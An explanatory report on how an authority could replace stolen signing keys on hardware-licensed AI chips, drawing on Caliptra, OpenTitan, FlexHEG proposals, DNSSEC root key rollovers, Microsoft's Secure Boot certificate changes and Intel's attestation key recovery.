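CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes the counters in Caliptra systems. The chip burns one fuse for each step, so a counter with 128 fuses can reach 128. Binary numbers would fit far more steps into the same space, but they would not work because a burned fuse can't be reset. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100), for example, would mean changing two fuses from 1 back to 0.

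The recommended layout stores each bit three times and counts it as burned if any copy reads 1. This suits fuses because they are much more likely to stick at 0 than to change to 1 by themselves. If the power fails halfway through a burn, the count cannot fall, and the chip finishes the burn the next time it starts.

Parts of the system can keep a release's version number separate from the oldest version the chip will accept. For example, a release numbered 10 may leave the minimum at 7, so that operators can return to versions 7 to 9 if something goes wrong. An authority replacing a stolen key must eventually raise the minimum, which removes that option. If it does so at once and the new firmware has a serious fault, operators can't return to the old version, and the manufacturer would have to fix the fault in another release numbered at or above the new minimum.

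The main firmware counter in Caliptra has 128 fuses. At one fuse a month, they would last more than ten years, but ordinary security fixes use up the same fuses as key replacements. When none are left, the chip still enforces the highest minimum version number but can't exclude any more releases. If firmware with that number trusted a license key that someone later stole, the counter could not block that firmware.

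A thief with the firmware key could use up the counter on purpose by signing a release with the highest possible number. Caliptra lets only code in ROM burn these fuses, and that code acts only on authenticated firmware, but a forgery with a valid signature would pass that check. The counter can't keep out this thief, who can give forged firmware any version number. Only revoking the firmware key can do that, and revocation also blocks every older release signed with the same key, including any that trusted a stolen license key.

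Caliptra also has a fuse that turns off rollback protection, for companies that handle it elsewhere in the system. The CHIPS Alliance warns against burning this fuse on production devices. The owner of a governed chip might want to burn it, so the manufacturer would need to lock it before selling the chip. Caliptra's startup measurements include the fuse's setting, which would let the authority check it.

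### Certificates under a higher key

An authority could replace license keys more often if it certified them with a higher key. It would use the higher key to sign a certificate, a short message naming the current license key, and the chip would accept only licenses signed with the key named in its newest certificate. The authority would sign licenses with the license key every day, but it could keep the higher key offline in a vault and take it out a few times a year.

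OpenTitan uses this approach for its owner's keys, which sign the software running above the chip maker's code. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner signs a command that unlocks the chip. Either that owner or the chip's maker then signs a list of the new owner's keys. The chip checks this signature and writes the keys into whichever of its two slots is free. It disables the old keys only after software signed with a new key has started successfully, so a damaged list does not leave the chip unusable.

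The two slots are in rewritable memory, so an owner can change keys any number of times. Each new set has a higher number than the last. OpenTitan's memory is inside the chip, so an attacker would struggle to restore an earlier copy. A GPU that kept its certificates in a separate memory chip would need a rollback counter in fuses to protect them.

OpenTitan's rules would need to change to suit a licensing system. The chip's maker can approve new keys but can't unlock a chip without the current owner's consent. That protects customers from the manufacturer, but it would let a hostile buyer who held the owner's keys refuse any replacement. The outgoing owner can also use its keys to approve their replacements. That works for a planned change but is dangerous after a theft, because the thief can approve replacements too.

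Certificates could partly solve the replacement problem in Petrie's 2025 design. The manufacturer could wire a higher verification key into each security block, and each license would come with a certificate for the key that signed it. The authority could then start using a new license key at any time. But the main block design loses all its stored data when it loses power, so it could not keep a lasting record that the first certificate was out of date. A thief could keep using the stolen license key with its old certificate.

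Without permanent memory, a block can therefore accept a new key but can't permanently reject an old one. Petrie's variant with antifuses in each block provides that memory, but an owner could prevent revocation by disabling the outside voltage supply.

### Theft of the topmost key

The authority can replace a stolen license key by using the higher key to name a new one. If someone steals the highest key, the authority has no key above it to prove who the rightful holder is. The authority and the thief can each sign a certificate with the next version number, and a chip will accept whichever arrives first. The other side can then override that certificate with a higher version number. But if the thief has the chip, the thief decides which certificates reach it, so the authority can't regain control of it.

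A chip can accept a replacement for its top key only if it already trusted that replacement before the theft. Spare fuse slots are therefore most useful for top keys, with certificates below them for routine changes. With four top keys and a 128-step counter for certificates, an authority could replace license keys monthly for five years, using 60 steps, and still have three spare top keys in case of a theft.

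The thief might try to revoke the spares first. On Jetson Thor, the manufacturer can help prevent this by enabling a rule that lets software signed with one key revoke only lower-numbered keys. A thief with key 0 then can't revoke key 1, so the rightful holder of key 1 can still use it to revoke key 0. Theft of a high-numbered spare would be much more serious, so the manufacturer should guard the highest-numbered keys most closely.

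Even then, each chip has to receive the command to revoke the stolen key. Until it does, it will accept signatures from both the stolen key and the spare.

### When the signature scheme itself fails

Spare keys and hierarchies offer little help if someone finds a way to compute private keys from verification keys, because even the top key fails. Unused spares in Caliptra would be safe for slightly longer, since the firmware contains the full active key but only hashes of the others, and an attacker can't compute a private key from a hash. That protection ends when the manufacturer releases firmware containing the full spare key.

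A chip can switch to another signature scheme only if it can check the new signatures. Petrie's 2024 design checks licenses in firmware, so a firmware update could add a new scheme for licenses. The chip would still check that update with the scheme in its boot ROM, so an attacker who had broken that scheme could sign updates too.

Caliptra and OpenTitan therefore support two kinds of signature from the start. A Caliptra chip can require both an elliptic-curve signature and a quantum-resistant one on the same firmware. The chip then stays protected if only one scheme is broken, even if nobody can get an update to it. A chip that accepted either signature alone would be weaker than one with a single scheme, because breaking either scheme would be enough.

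In Caliptra's format, an elliptic-curve signature takes 96 bytes and a newer ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627. The extra size hardly matters for firmware, but a chip with a thousand security blocks would need about 4.6 megabytes of signatures for each round of licenses.

Each LMS key can safely sign only a fixed number of messages. With Caliptra's settings that number is 32,768, so all 32 keys together can sign about 1.05 million. That is plenty for firmware, but issuing daily licenses to a million chips would use up the total in little more than a day. The CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the 32 keys in several hardware security modules in different places, which would also make them harder to steal together.

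The blocks in Petrie's 2025 design cannot change schemes, so different blocks would use different ones. Some would use various public-key schemes, and others would share a secret 256-bit key with the authority. A third kind would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and each license would have to supply 50 of them. If one scheme failed, an attacker would unlock only the blocks that used it, and the chip would remain unusable if enough others stayed locked. The blocks with 10,000 secret bits would become less secure with use, however, because a hundred licenses could reveal half of the bits.

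### What the 2026 results mean for chips

AI systems have made this problem more pressing. In July 2026, researchers using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model's work took about 60 hours. The finding does not affect signature systems in use.

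The attack does not break the schemes in Caliptra or OpenTitan. ML-DSA and HAWK depend on different hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LMS and SLH-DSA depend only on hash functions. The attack matters to chip designers mainly because reviewers missed the weakness for years. A manufacturer that built only one new scheme into a boot ROM would risk a similar undiscovered weakness for the life of the chip.

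A chip can also stay in use after its key length has become too weak. The US standards agency NIST ruled out 1024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013 for this reason. Nvidia's Jetson Orin examples and OpenTitan's ownership design both use 3072-bit RSA keys. An older chip whose boot ROM can check only 1024-bit signatures would stay exposed to forgery, because no update could give it a longer key.

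Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that this is a good time for AI to become skilled at breaking cryptography. The world is already moving from RSA and elliptic curves to quantum-resistant schemes, and early attacks could expose weak new schemes before they spread. Green's argument is more reassuring for software, which can change schemes in an update, than for chips already in service.

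Researchers who find a serious weakness may keep the details secret so that attackers can't use them. An authority might then have to decide whether to start replacing keys based only on a private warning that its scheme is weak. Some warnings are easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can test a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers keys. Experts need much longer to assess a claim that an attack is merely faster than earlier ones. If an attack is practical against the full-strength scheme, the authority could generate a throwaway key pair, publish only the verification key, and ask the researchers to sign a message it chooses. A valid signature would prove that the attack works without revealing the method.

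## Replacing a key across a chip fleet, step by step

An authority replacing a stolen key wants to shut out the thief quickly without stopping the chips of innocent owners. These aims conflict, so the order of the steps matters. The procedure below assumes that owners cooperate and that their chips can accept a new key, so it excludes chips whose only verification key is hardwired.

| Step | Risk if too early | Risk if too late |
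|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish which key is lost | The authority replaces the wrong key | The thief keeps signing while investigators look for certainty |
| 2. Stop signing with it | Innocent owners' chips run out of allowance | Genuine signatures make forgeries harder to spot |
| 3. Create or activate a successor | An intruder who is still inside steals the new key too | Every later step waits |
| 4. Authorize it with a key the thief lacks | Approvers sign before checking that the new key is genuine | Chips can't tell the new key from one the thief offers |
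| 5. Distribute it | An untested update disables chips | Forged licenses keep working |
| 6. Confirm installation by attestation | The report describes the chip before its restart | The authority doesn't know which chips a revocation would stop |
| 7. Revoke the old key | Chips without the new key accept nothing | Chips accept both keys |
| 8. Raise the rollback counter | Operators can't retreat from a faulty release | Owners can reload firmware that trusts the stolen key |
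| 9. Reissue licenses | Chips reject signatures from a key they don't yet trust | Updated chips have no allowance |

In Petrie's 2024 design, steps 7 and 8 are a single action when the license key is stolen, because blocking the old firmware also blocks the verification key inside it.

### Deciding which key to replace

If the thief has only the license key, the manufacturer can use a firmware update to replace it. If the thief has the firmware key, the manufacturer first has to move chips to a spare firmware key, because the thief could override any such update. When investigators can't tell which key leaked, replacing the firmware key first is safer.

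DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects the internet's address records, has a written plan for losing its topmost key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), a standing committee decides whether to replace the key. The operator must be able to publish an interim key within 48 hours, and it creates a permanent one at a formal ceremony within 90 days. A licensing authority could also use an interim key if its license keys were in firmware or certificates, but if they were in fuses, the interim key would use up one of a chip's few spare slots.

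### When to stop signing

Suppose a million chips have 7-day licenses and renew them evenly through the week. If the authority stops signing, about 143,000 licenses expire each day, and the whole fleet is idle after a week. If owners need 30 days to install the new key, many chips will stand idle for about three weeks. With 90-day licenses, about 11,000 expire each day, and a third of the fleet would be idle by day 30. Forged licenses would work throughout, so stopping before the new key is installed would hurt only honest owners.

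The authority may therefore have to keep signing with the stolen key for chips that have not yet updated. It can limit the damage by keeping these allowances small and recording every license. *DNSSEC Operational Practices, Version 2* (Kolkman, 2012) describes a similar overlap for internet addresses. Each domain has a key, and the domain above it publishes that key's fingerprint. If the owner of a domain withdraws a stolen key before the new fingerprint appears, the thief's records look valid and the owner's look false. An authority would cause the same problem if it signed only with a new license key that chips did not yet trust.

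DNSSEC-Tools' *Emergency KSK Rollover (KSK Compromise)* makes the opposite choice and accepts an interruption, on the grounds that forged data is worse than being temporarily unable to check genuine data. An authority could do the same by revoking the old key on every chip it can reach, even if some chips then stop. Revoking the key would at least block forgeries on those chips, which the authority could not do just by ceasing to sign with it.

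### Approving the new key

A chip should not accept a new key merely because the old one signed it. *Trust Anchor Update* (StJohns, 2007) defines how DNSSEC software replaces trusted keys automatically. In it, StJohns warns that a thief with one trusted key might add their own key and revoke all the others.

As one safeguard, a server accepts a new key only if it is still on the published list after 30 days, according to documentation hosted by Progress Linux. This gives the rightful owner time to notice an impostor. Because 30 days is too long to wait after a theft, the owner can publish stand-by keys in advance and, once servers have accepted them, revoke the active key at any time. IETF's *Protocol Action* (2013) states that the method protects against the theft of all but one of the trusted keys.

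Stand-by keys suit chips better than a waiting period, because an isolated chip can't monitor a published list for a month. Chip makers could also copy DNSSEC's rule that a key must sign its own revocation. A thief could then revoke only the stolen key, which would help the authority. An owner who has lost every copy of a key can't revoke it, but after a theft the authority normally still has its own copy.

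### Installing first, revoking second

Microsoft is taking the middle steps on Windows computers as it replaces the certificate they use to check the boot manager, the program that starts Windows. It is doing so because attackers were exploiting old boot managers that had genuine signatures but a known flaw, not because anyone stole the key. The order of operations on each device would be the same for a stolen key, but the replacement would be more urgent because the thief could sign new forgeries.

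Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) tells administrators to add the new certificate, install a boot manager signed under it, and check that both are in place. They block the old certificate and raise a minimum version number only after that check. The software prevents them from doing these steps out of order. Some computers' firmware can't process the changes, so Microsoft recommends trying them on one device of each type first. An authority would have to test every combination of board and firmware, including boards that share a product name but have different security chips, as versions of Nvidia's A100 do.

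Confirming the result can be difficult. Microsoft wrote in its guidance for businesses that it did not yet have a way to confirm that the new minimum version number had taken effect. For chips, Petrie's 2024 paper suggests adding the rollback counter's value to the attestation if it is missing. The authority should request the attestation after the restart and include a fresh random number in the request so that the owner can't send an old attestation.

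Microsoft warns that a server that starts many computers over a network can't switch to new boot files until all of those computers trust the new certificate. A data center that loads one firmware image onto thousands of boards would have the same problem, so a few boards that don't yet trust the new key could delay the whole site. The data center could keep two images during the changeover, but staff would then have to track which board needed which.

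In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off, so it has none when it restarts after the update. Under the 2024 design, the authority can avoid a delay by sending the firmware together with a license signed with the new key. It should first ask for the highest license number the chip has used, in case a forged license has raised that number. Under the 2025 design, the authority can't prepare licenses in advance, because the blocks generate new random numbers after power returns.

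### Making owners update

Even cooperative owners put off updates. Petrie (2024) suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment for future chip purchases. Proposals in a set of reports published in April 2025 go further by building an update deadline into the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a system called FlexHEG, which would enclose each AI chip together with a second processor, the guarantee processor, that can check and block the chip's work.

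*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) begins with voluntary updates, which the developer signs and publishes for owners to install when they like. These are enough if the processor only reports which rules it follows, because the report identifies the version, but not if every chip has to follow a new rule or stop trusting a stolen key.

The processor can require signatures from *k* of *n* approvers so that no one party can impose an update alone. It computes a hash of the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of approvers, and accepts the update once *k* different approvers on the list have signed. Petrie and Aarne suggest a higher threshold for replacing the whole system than for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. An update can also change the list of approvers, so the others can remove an approver whose key was stolen.

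Owners then need a reason to install what the approvers have signed. Petrie and Aarne propose that each operating license include a minimum firmware version. If a chip running version 7 receives a license that requires version 8, the guarantee processor blocks the chip until the owner installs version 8. It also blocks a chip that has run too long without a new license. This works without an internet connection because licenses and updates can arrive by any route. However, an owner with a three-month license can ignore an update for three months. Shorter licenses reduce that delay but create more work for isolated sites. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licenses through data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so nothing can leak out.

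A minimum firmware version does little when a license key is stolen, because the thief can write "version 1" into every forged license. An authority also doesn't need it to move honest owners to a new license key, because version 7 would reject licenses signed with the new key and those owners would have to install version 8 to keep their chips running. The minimum version is more useful when the firmware has a flaw or a firmware key is stolen, but the license key is still safe.

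*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a different deadline, the expiry of the firmware itself. Each release specifies its own lifetime, perhaps one month for early versions and three months for later ones. When an onboard clock reaches the end of that lifetime, the device locks down or falls back to a restricted mode. Someone who has stolen only the license key can't extend the lifetime, because that requires signatures from the firmware's approvers.

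If the approvers can't agree on a new release, every chip could lock down. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. If one approver's signature were enough, a government could secretly extend old firmware for its own data centers, and the chips there would keep accepting the stolen license key. Requiring a majority makes this harder. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that approvers keep their keys in devices that number each signature, so that nobody can secretly sign two conflicting releases.

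### Calculating the exposure window

For a cooperating owner's chip, the exposure window is approximately

*W* = *t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>distribute</sub> + *t*<sub>install</sub> + *a*.

The first four terms are the times needed to detect the theft, choose a response and produce a new key, deliver the update, and put it into force with the old key revoked. The chip then rejects the old key's signatures, but an employee or intruder may have already loaded a forged license. The last term, *a*, is the allowance that such a license leaves on the chip.

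This example assumes that detection takes 42 days, the time from the first known use of Microsoft's stolen key until the company recognized the forged tokens. The other times come from IANA's plan, which gives two days to produce an interim key and 30 days' notice before the changeover. The example divides those 30 days into 10 for distribution and 20 for installation. It also assumes that chips reject any license longer than the standard one.

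| Part of the window | 7-day licenses | 90-day licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 42 days | 42 days |
| Decide | 2 days | 2 days |
| Distribute | 10 days | 10 days |
| Install | 20 days | 20 days |
| Remaining allowance, at most | 7 days | 90 days |
| **Total** | **81 days** | **164 days** |

Detection takes up just over half of the window with 7-day licenses, while the remaining allowance takes up just over half with 90-day licenses. If the authority found the theft in nine days, the time DigiNotar took to find its first false certificates, the totals would fall to 48 and 131 days, and installation would become the largest part of the 48-day total. If the thief had held the key for two years before anyone noticed, as may have happened at Microsoft, the totals would be 769 and 852 days, so license length would make little difference.

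If the chip loses its allowance when it powers off, as in Petrie's designs, a full restart removes the last term, and both totals in the table fall to 74 days. For an authority with 90-day licenses, requiring a restart shortens the window slightly more than switching to 7-day licenses would.

License length also limits how long an owner can postpone the update. If the authority stops signing with the old key once it has distributed the new one, and the owner waits until the last genuine license runs out, the install time is up to 7 days with short licenses or 90 with long ones, instead of 20. Even with a restart that clears the allowance, the window is up to 61 days with short licenses and 144 with long ones. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could save up usage by leaving a chip idle, so the delay could be longer still if licenses count clock cycles instead of days.

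Very short licenses risk expiring before anyone can renew them. Kolkman notes the same problem with the signatures that link one DNSSEC key to another, which should last longer than two days if only so that an administrator can take a weekend off. He suggests a compromise of between a week and several months. An authority that can detect theft quickly has good reason to choose the short end of that range, but one that takes a year to notice a theft would gain much more from better detection than from shorter licenses.

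### What a replacement costs

A large training run spreads one computation over thousands of chips, so stopping a few can halt them all. With notice, the operator can save the run's progress and resume after a restart. If an authority revokes a key without warning, the run loses everything since its last save. An orderly replacement should therefore let operators choose a maintenance window before a final deadline.

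Suppose restarting takes each of a million chips out of service for two hours, and an hour of a chip's time is worth $2. The lost time would cost $4 million. If the authority did the steps in the wrong order and stopped signing too early, leaving the whole fleet idle for a week, the lost time would cost $336 million.

Failed updates may cost more than the downtime. If one update in a thousand permanently disabled a chip, a fleet of a million would lose 1,000 chips, or $30 million at $30,000 each. At that rate, if failures were independent, updating 10,000 chips would have a 99.995% chance of disabling at least one. In practice, failures would probably cluster on particular board types, so it is worth testing each type first.

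Operators can reduce these losses by keeping the old firmware until the new version has started successfully. Android's documentation describes devices with two copies of their software, each with its own rollback numbers. A manufacturer could wait for a successful start, and perhaps a day of normal work, before raising the rollback counter past the older copy's number. Waiting the extra day would lengthen the exposure window.

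An authority must also consider that a theft report may be wrong. With the figures above, an orderly replacement costs about $34 million before engineering work. If there is a 17% chance that the theft is real, replacement is worthwhile only if it would prevent about $200 million of harm from a real theft. Replacing keys after a false alarm also permanently uses up a spare key or a counter step. Microsoft warns that even reformatting a computer's disk will not undo a revocation.

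A malicious revocation could be worse, because an attacker who gained the power to revoke keys could time it to stop a rival's chips during an important training run. Requiring more approvals to revoke a key than to add one would make this harder, but would also slow the response to a real theft.

Approvers can do similar damage by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to approve any update, so that everyone else's firmware expires while its own chips keep running.

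### The dispute over replaceable keys

People disagree about whether a license key should be replaceable at all, and Petrie has worked on both designs that allow it and designs that don't. The 2025 security blocks have a verification key fixed in their wiring, while FlexHEG lets approvers change almost everything, including who approves later changes.

If a stolen key can't be replaced, the thief can use it for as long as the chips that trust it last. Replacing the key can cut that time from years to weeks or months, at least on chips whose owners cooperate.

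The power to replace keys could also be used to take over the fleet. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, holds that whoever has the license signing key is in effect the governing authority. Whoever can replace that key can therefore appoint a new authority. A government could, for example, order a manufacturer to release firmware that trusts only that government's license key. Owners abroad might refuse the update, but if their current firmware had an expiry date to make careless owners install repairs, they would lose the use of their chips when it expired.

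A fixed key protects owners only against someone else taking over the authority's role. The authority that holds the key can still stop their chips by declining to renew licenses. A buyer who trusts the present authority but fears a future government might therefore prefer a fixed key, while a regulator worried about theft would prefer one it can replace.

Voting rules can prevent some seizures. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a state can block an update alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) They expect major states to insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise combine against them. But if a state with a veto had stolen the license key, it could refuse to approve the replacement. The other states would then have to either let all the chips lock down or extend firmware that trusted the stolen key.

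Another option is to limit what an update can change. Petrie and Aarne note that a lasting promise not to make certain updates requires code that nobody can modify, so repairing a flaw in that code would need the owners' cooperation. A short rule about keys would at least be easier to test than a whole firmware release.

Stand-by keys chosen before sale are a better compromise than either a permanently fixed key or an unrestricted power to replace keys. They allow a few recoveries, and owners know in advance which keys could take control of their chips. A government could not seize the fleet just by pressuring the manufacturer to sign an update, because it would need one of those private keys. This protection works only if the manufacturer doesn't hold the stand-by private keys and its ordinary updates can't change the list of trusted keys.

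## What large key replacements have achieved

No one has yet replaced the keys on a fleet of licensed AI chips, but Microsoft and the operators of the internet's address system have changed keys on many more devices than such a fleet would include. Both planned their changes years ahead. Leaks and newly discovered flaws have forced other replacements, which are closer to what a licensing authority would face after a theft.

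### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

A PC's firmware uses Secure Boot to check the software that starts the operating system. Most PCs made since 2012 have it, and for years they came with Microsoft certificates issued in 2011. Those certificates began to expire in June 2026, so Microsoft has been adding 2023 replacements to PCs already in use.

Three levels of keys determine what software a PC will start. The top key, called the platform key, belongs to the PC's manufacturer and authorizes changes to the key exchange keys, one of which is Microsoft's. A key exchange key authorizes changes to two lists in the firmware. The first contains certificates whose software may start, and the second contains software and certificates that the firmware must block. Microsoft can use its old key exchange key to add certificates to the first list, but to replace that key it needs a signature made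 with each manufacturer's platform key. If a manufacturer has gone out of business or lost its platform key, nobody can provide the signature.

Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* (2025) describes a task that runs on each selected PC every 12 hours and does the following:

1. It adds the new certificate for the Windows boot manager to the list of allowed certificates.
2. If the PC trusts the 2011 certificate for other companies' startup software, it adds the two certificates that replace it. One of them covers firmware on add-in cards.
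3. It adds Microsoft's new key exchange key.
4. It installs a boot manager signed under the new certificate, which takes effect after a restart.

Each step must succeed before the next begins. The task waits for the PC to restart for some other reason, such as installing its monthly updates. An AI chip in the middle of a long training run might not restart for weeks.

The PC's own firmware has to store the new certificates, and some firmware does this badly. Microsoft therefore sorts PCs into groups by manufacturer, motherboard, firmware version and other details, and tracks results from PCs that send it diagnostic data. Once a group has had enough successes and no failures, Microsoft includes the change in that group's monthly updates. It pauses the change for groups with known problems and lists some groups as unsupported because of hardware limits. If Microsoft has no data on a group,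 the organization that owns the PCs has to run its own tests.

The more PCs an update succeeds on without a failure, the stronger the evidence that it is reliable. If the update fails on a fraction *p* of the PCs in a group, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, that chance falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299, the same number as in the calculation for random inspections. Microsoft advises organizations to test at least four PCs of each type. Four tests would all succeed 66% of the time even if the update failed on one PC in ten, so they mainly catch faults that affect most PCs of a type. A licensing authority would have far fewer types of board to test, and could collect hundreds of results for each one before updating the rest.

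### Progress after the June 2026 expiry

Microsoft was still expanding delivery of the new Secure Boot certificates when the first old ones expired. Clubic's *Votre PC Windows 11 pourrait enfin recevoir les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) reported on June 24 that more of the Windows 11 PCs still waiting would receive the new certificates automatically. Sixteen days later, Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) reported that Microsoft had suspended the update on some PCs because their firmware was incompatible. Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026) reported that some older devices might never be able to install the latest certificate because their manufacturers no longer supply updates.

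The best-known replacement of startup keys is Microsoft's replacement of the certificates on Windows PCs. The 2011 certificate for the Windows boot manager was due to expire in October 2026. As of December, Microsoft does not appear to have published the share of PCs that have all the new certificates, and it has only partial data because many PCs send no diagnostics.

According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC that misses the change still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates, but it can't receive new protections for the startup process, including lists of newly blocked software. Such a PC needs a firmware update, which the manufacturer may offer only while it still supports the model. Microsoft suggests that organizations consider replacing unsupported PCs whose firmware can't handle the change.

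The consequences are mild because a PC's firmware generally goes on accepting software signed under the old certificates after they expire. A thief with one of the 2011 private keys could therefore still sign software that the PC would start. To prevent this, Microsoft would have to put the old certificate on each PC's blocked list, and any PC that had missed the new boot manager would then fail to start. Most of the work so far has gone into adding new keys. An authority responding to a theft would also have to remove the stolen one.

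Missing one replacement can also prevent a device from getting later ones. Windows PCs use a different set of certificates to confirm that they have reached Microsoft's real update servers. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) says that some of these expire on May 17 and June 19, 2027. Most PCs will get the new ones in monthly updates, but owners of some versions of Windows will need to take action. *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that PCs without the new certificates could stop receiving security fixes. Similarly, a spare AI chip that spent two years in a warehouse might trust only a firmware key that the manufacturer had stopped using. The manufacturer would need to keep an intermediate release, signed with the old key, to bring such chips up to date. If that key had been stolen, the chip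 could not distinguish the release from a forgery, so someone would have to supervise the installation.

### The first change of the DNSSEC root key

DNSSEC's signatures form a chain that ends in a single root key. Servers called resolvers look up internet addresses for users, and those that check the signatures each store the matching verification key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the root key. Changing it periodically limits how long an attacker has to compute the private key (APNIC, *Rolling the root key*, 2026).

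The first root key went into use in July 2010. ICANN planned to replace it in October 2017 but postponed the change for a year because it could not tell how many resolvers were ready. Staff used the extra time to examine the data, and to contact software developers who had not added the new key to their code and resolver operators who did not seem to be using it (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*).

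IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the new key as generated by ICANN in October 2016 and the old one as revoked in January 2019, so the change took more than 26 months. The new key took over on October 11, 2018, and few users noticed. APNIC Labs (2018) quotes an ICANN statement that it had heard of only two internet providers with outages around that time and had not yet found out why they occurred.

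### How operators measured readiness

The evidence that delayed the change came from a feature that was new in 2017. A resolver that supports it sends the root servers short identifiers of the root keys it trusts, and the servers' operators count how many resolvers list the new key. Only a small share of resolvers sent these signals at first, and many of the signals were unreliable. Some listed keys that were never used for the root. Others from a single internet address were inconsistent, listing the new key at one time and only the old one at another. Wessels and Arends suggest that several resolvers may have shared the address.

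Even accurate signals would not have shown how many people depended on each resolver. Suppose five out of 100 resolvers lack the new key. If each serves one household, hardly anyone will notice the change, but if one belongs to a national phone company, millions of people could lose service. A few days before the 2018 change, about 5% of the signals still came from resolvers without the new key, far more than the two reported outages would suggest. APNIC Labs warned that the signals were hard to interpret because they were linked to users only indirectly.

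A licensing authority could measure readiness more directly, because each attestation identifies the chip that sent it. The authority could list the chips that had not reported the new key and call their owners. It would also know each chip's computing power and could weight the results accordingly. It would still have to allow for forged attestations. This problem rarely arises with DNSSEC, because resolver operators gain nothing by lying about their keys.

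### The October 2026 change

ICANN originally planned to change the root key every three years. The pandemic disrupted the in-person ceremonies at which staff handle the key, and the next replacement, generated in 2023, never went into use. The manufacturer of the hardware security modules that held it was about to end support for them, so the key would have stayed in use after its hardware was no longer supported. ICANN switched to another company's modules and generated a new key in April 2024. An authority that created stand-by keys for chips would face the same problem, because it might have to keep those keys safe for longer than any one module is supported.

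Operators published the new key on January 11, 2025. The share of reporting resolvers that trusted it jumped 30 days later, when the waiting period in DNSSEC's automatic method ended. Some resolvers were slower, but those resolvers had until October 2026 to catch up, so the delay did not worry Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records with ICANN. After about 500 days, the share had passed 95%, in almost the same pattern as with the previous key. ICANN also reported a figure above 95% before the change.

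Removing old keys has been harder than adding new ones. In July 2026, about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still listed the 2010 key, more than seven years after ICANN revoked it. Some of these reports may be wrong, as some were in 2017. But a thief with a copy of the 2010 private key might be able to deceive the resolvers that really trusted it.

The root began signing only with the new key on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had finished on schedule and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no publicly known major disruption in the first days, but it did find a report of mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older that could no longer look up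 signed domains, so emails went undelivered. Failures could also appear later, because resolvers may keep the old list of keys in memory for up to two days.

An ASUS router failed because its manufacturer had not supplied the new key. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, tested a year-old model on the day after the change. Its newest official firmware, released on August 31, 2026, trusted only the old key, although the new one had been public for more than 19 months. Reddit's main page loaded without its images, which came from addresses the router rejected. The same lookups worked through Cloudflare and Google. The existing hardware needed only the new key, which volunteers who write alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added in February.

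Niiranen had installed every official update, so an owner's cooperation is not always enough. A chip fleet would depend on its manufacturers in the same way, and an authority could check each new firmware release for the stand-by key long before the key was needed. The symptoms were also intermittent. If only some boards in a data center had the new key, the failures might look like a network fault, and staff could lose days looking for the wrong problem.

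The 2017 key no longer signs the root, but resolvers will trust it until its planned revocation on January 11, 2027. The operators can allow this overlap because nobody is known to have stolen the key.

IANA plans to change the root key about every three years and to publish each new key about two years before it takes over, so the new key can also serve as a stand-by in an emergency. But operators will generate the next key only after each change, so for roughly one year in every three there will be no published successor. Resolvers will still trust the previous key for the first three months of that year. An authority could avoid such a gap by giving chips two stand-by keys and adding another each time it used one.

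### Intel's recovery of attestation keys

Intel has a standard procedure, which it calls trusted computing base recovery, for replacing the keys its processors use to sign attestations. It is one of the few ways to renew secrets inside chips that customers already have. The trusted computing base is the hardware, software and microcode (low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions) that a protected program has to rely on.

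The procedure works as follows:

1. Intel releases an update that closes the security hole and has a higher security version number.
2. The owner installs it and restarts the machine.
3. The processor combines a secret in its fuses with the new version number to derive a new key. A processor running older microcode can't derive that key.
4. Intel, which keeps a copy of that secret, recognizes the processor and certifies its new attestation key.
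5. Intel announces the new minimum version, and anyone who checks an attestation from an older version learns that it is out of date.

Because of step 5, the procedure can protect people even from owners who don't update. An attestation is useful only if someone else accepts it, so customers can refuse old ones. Chip licenses don't offer this protection, because the chip checks the license and the owner controls what reaches the chip.

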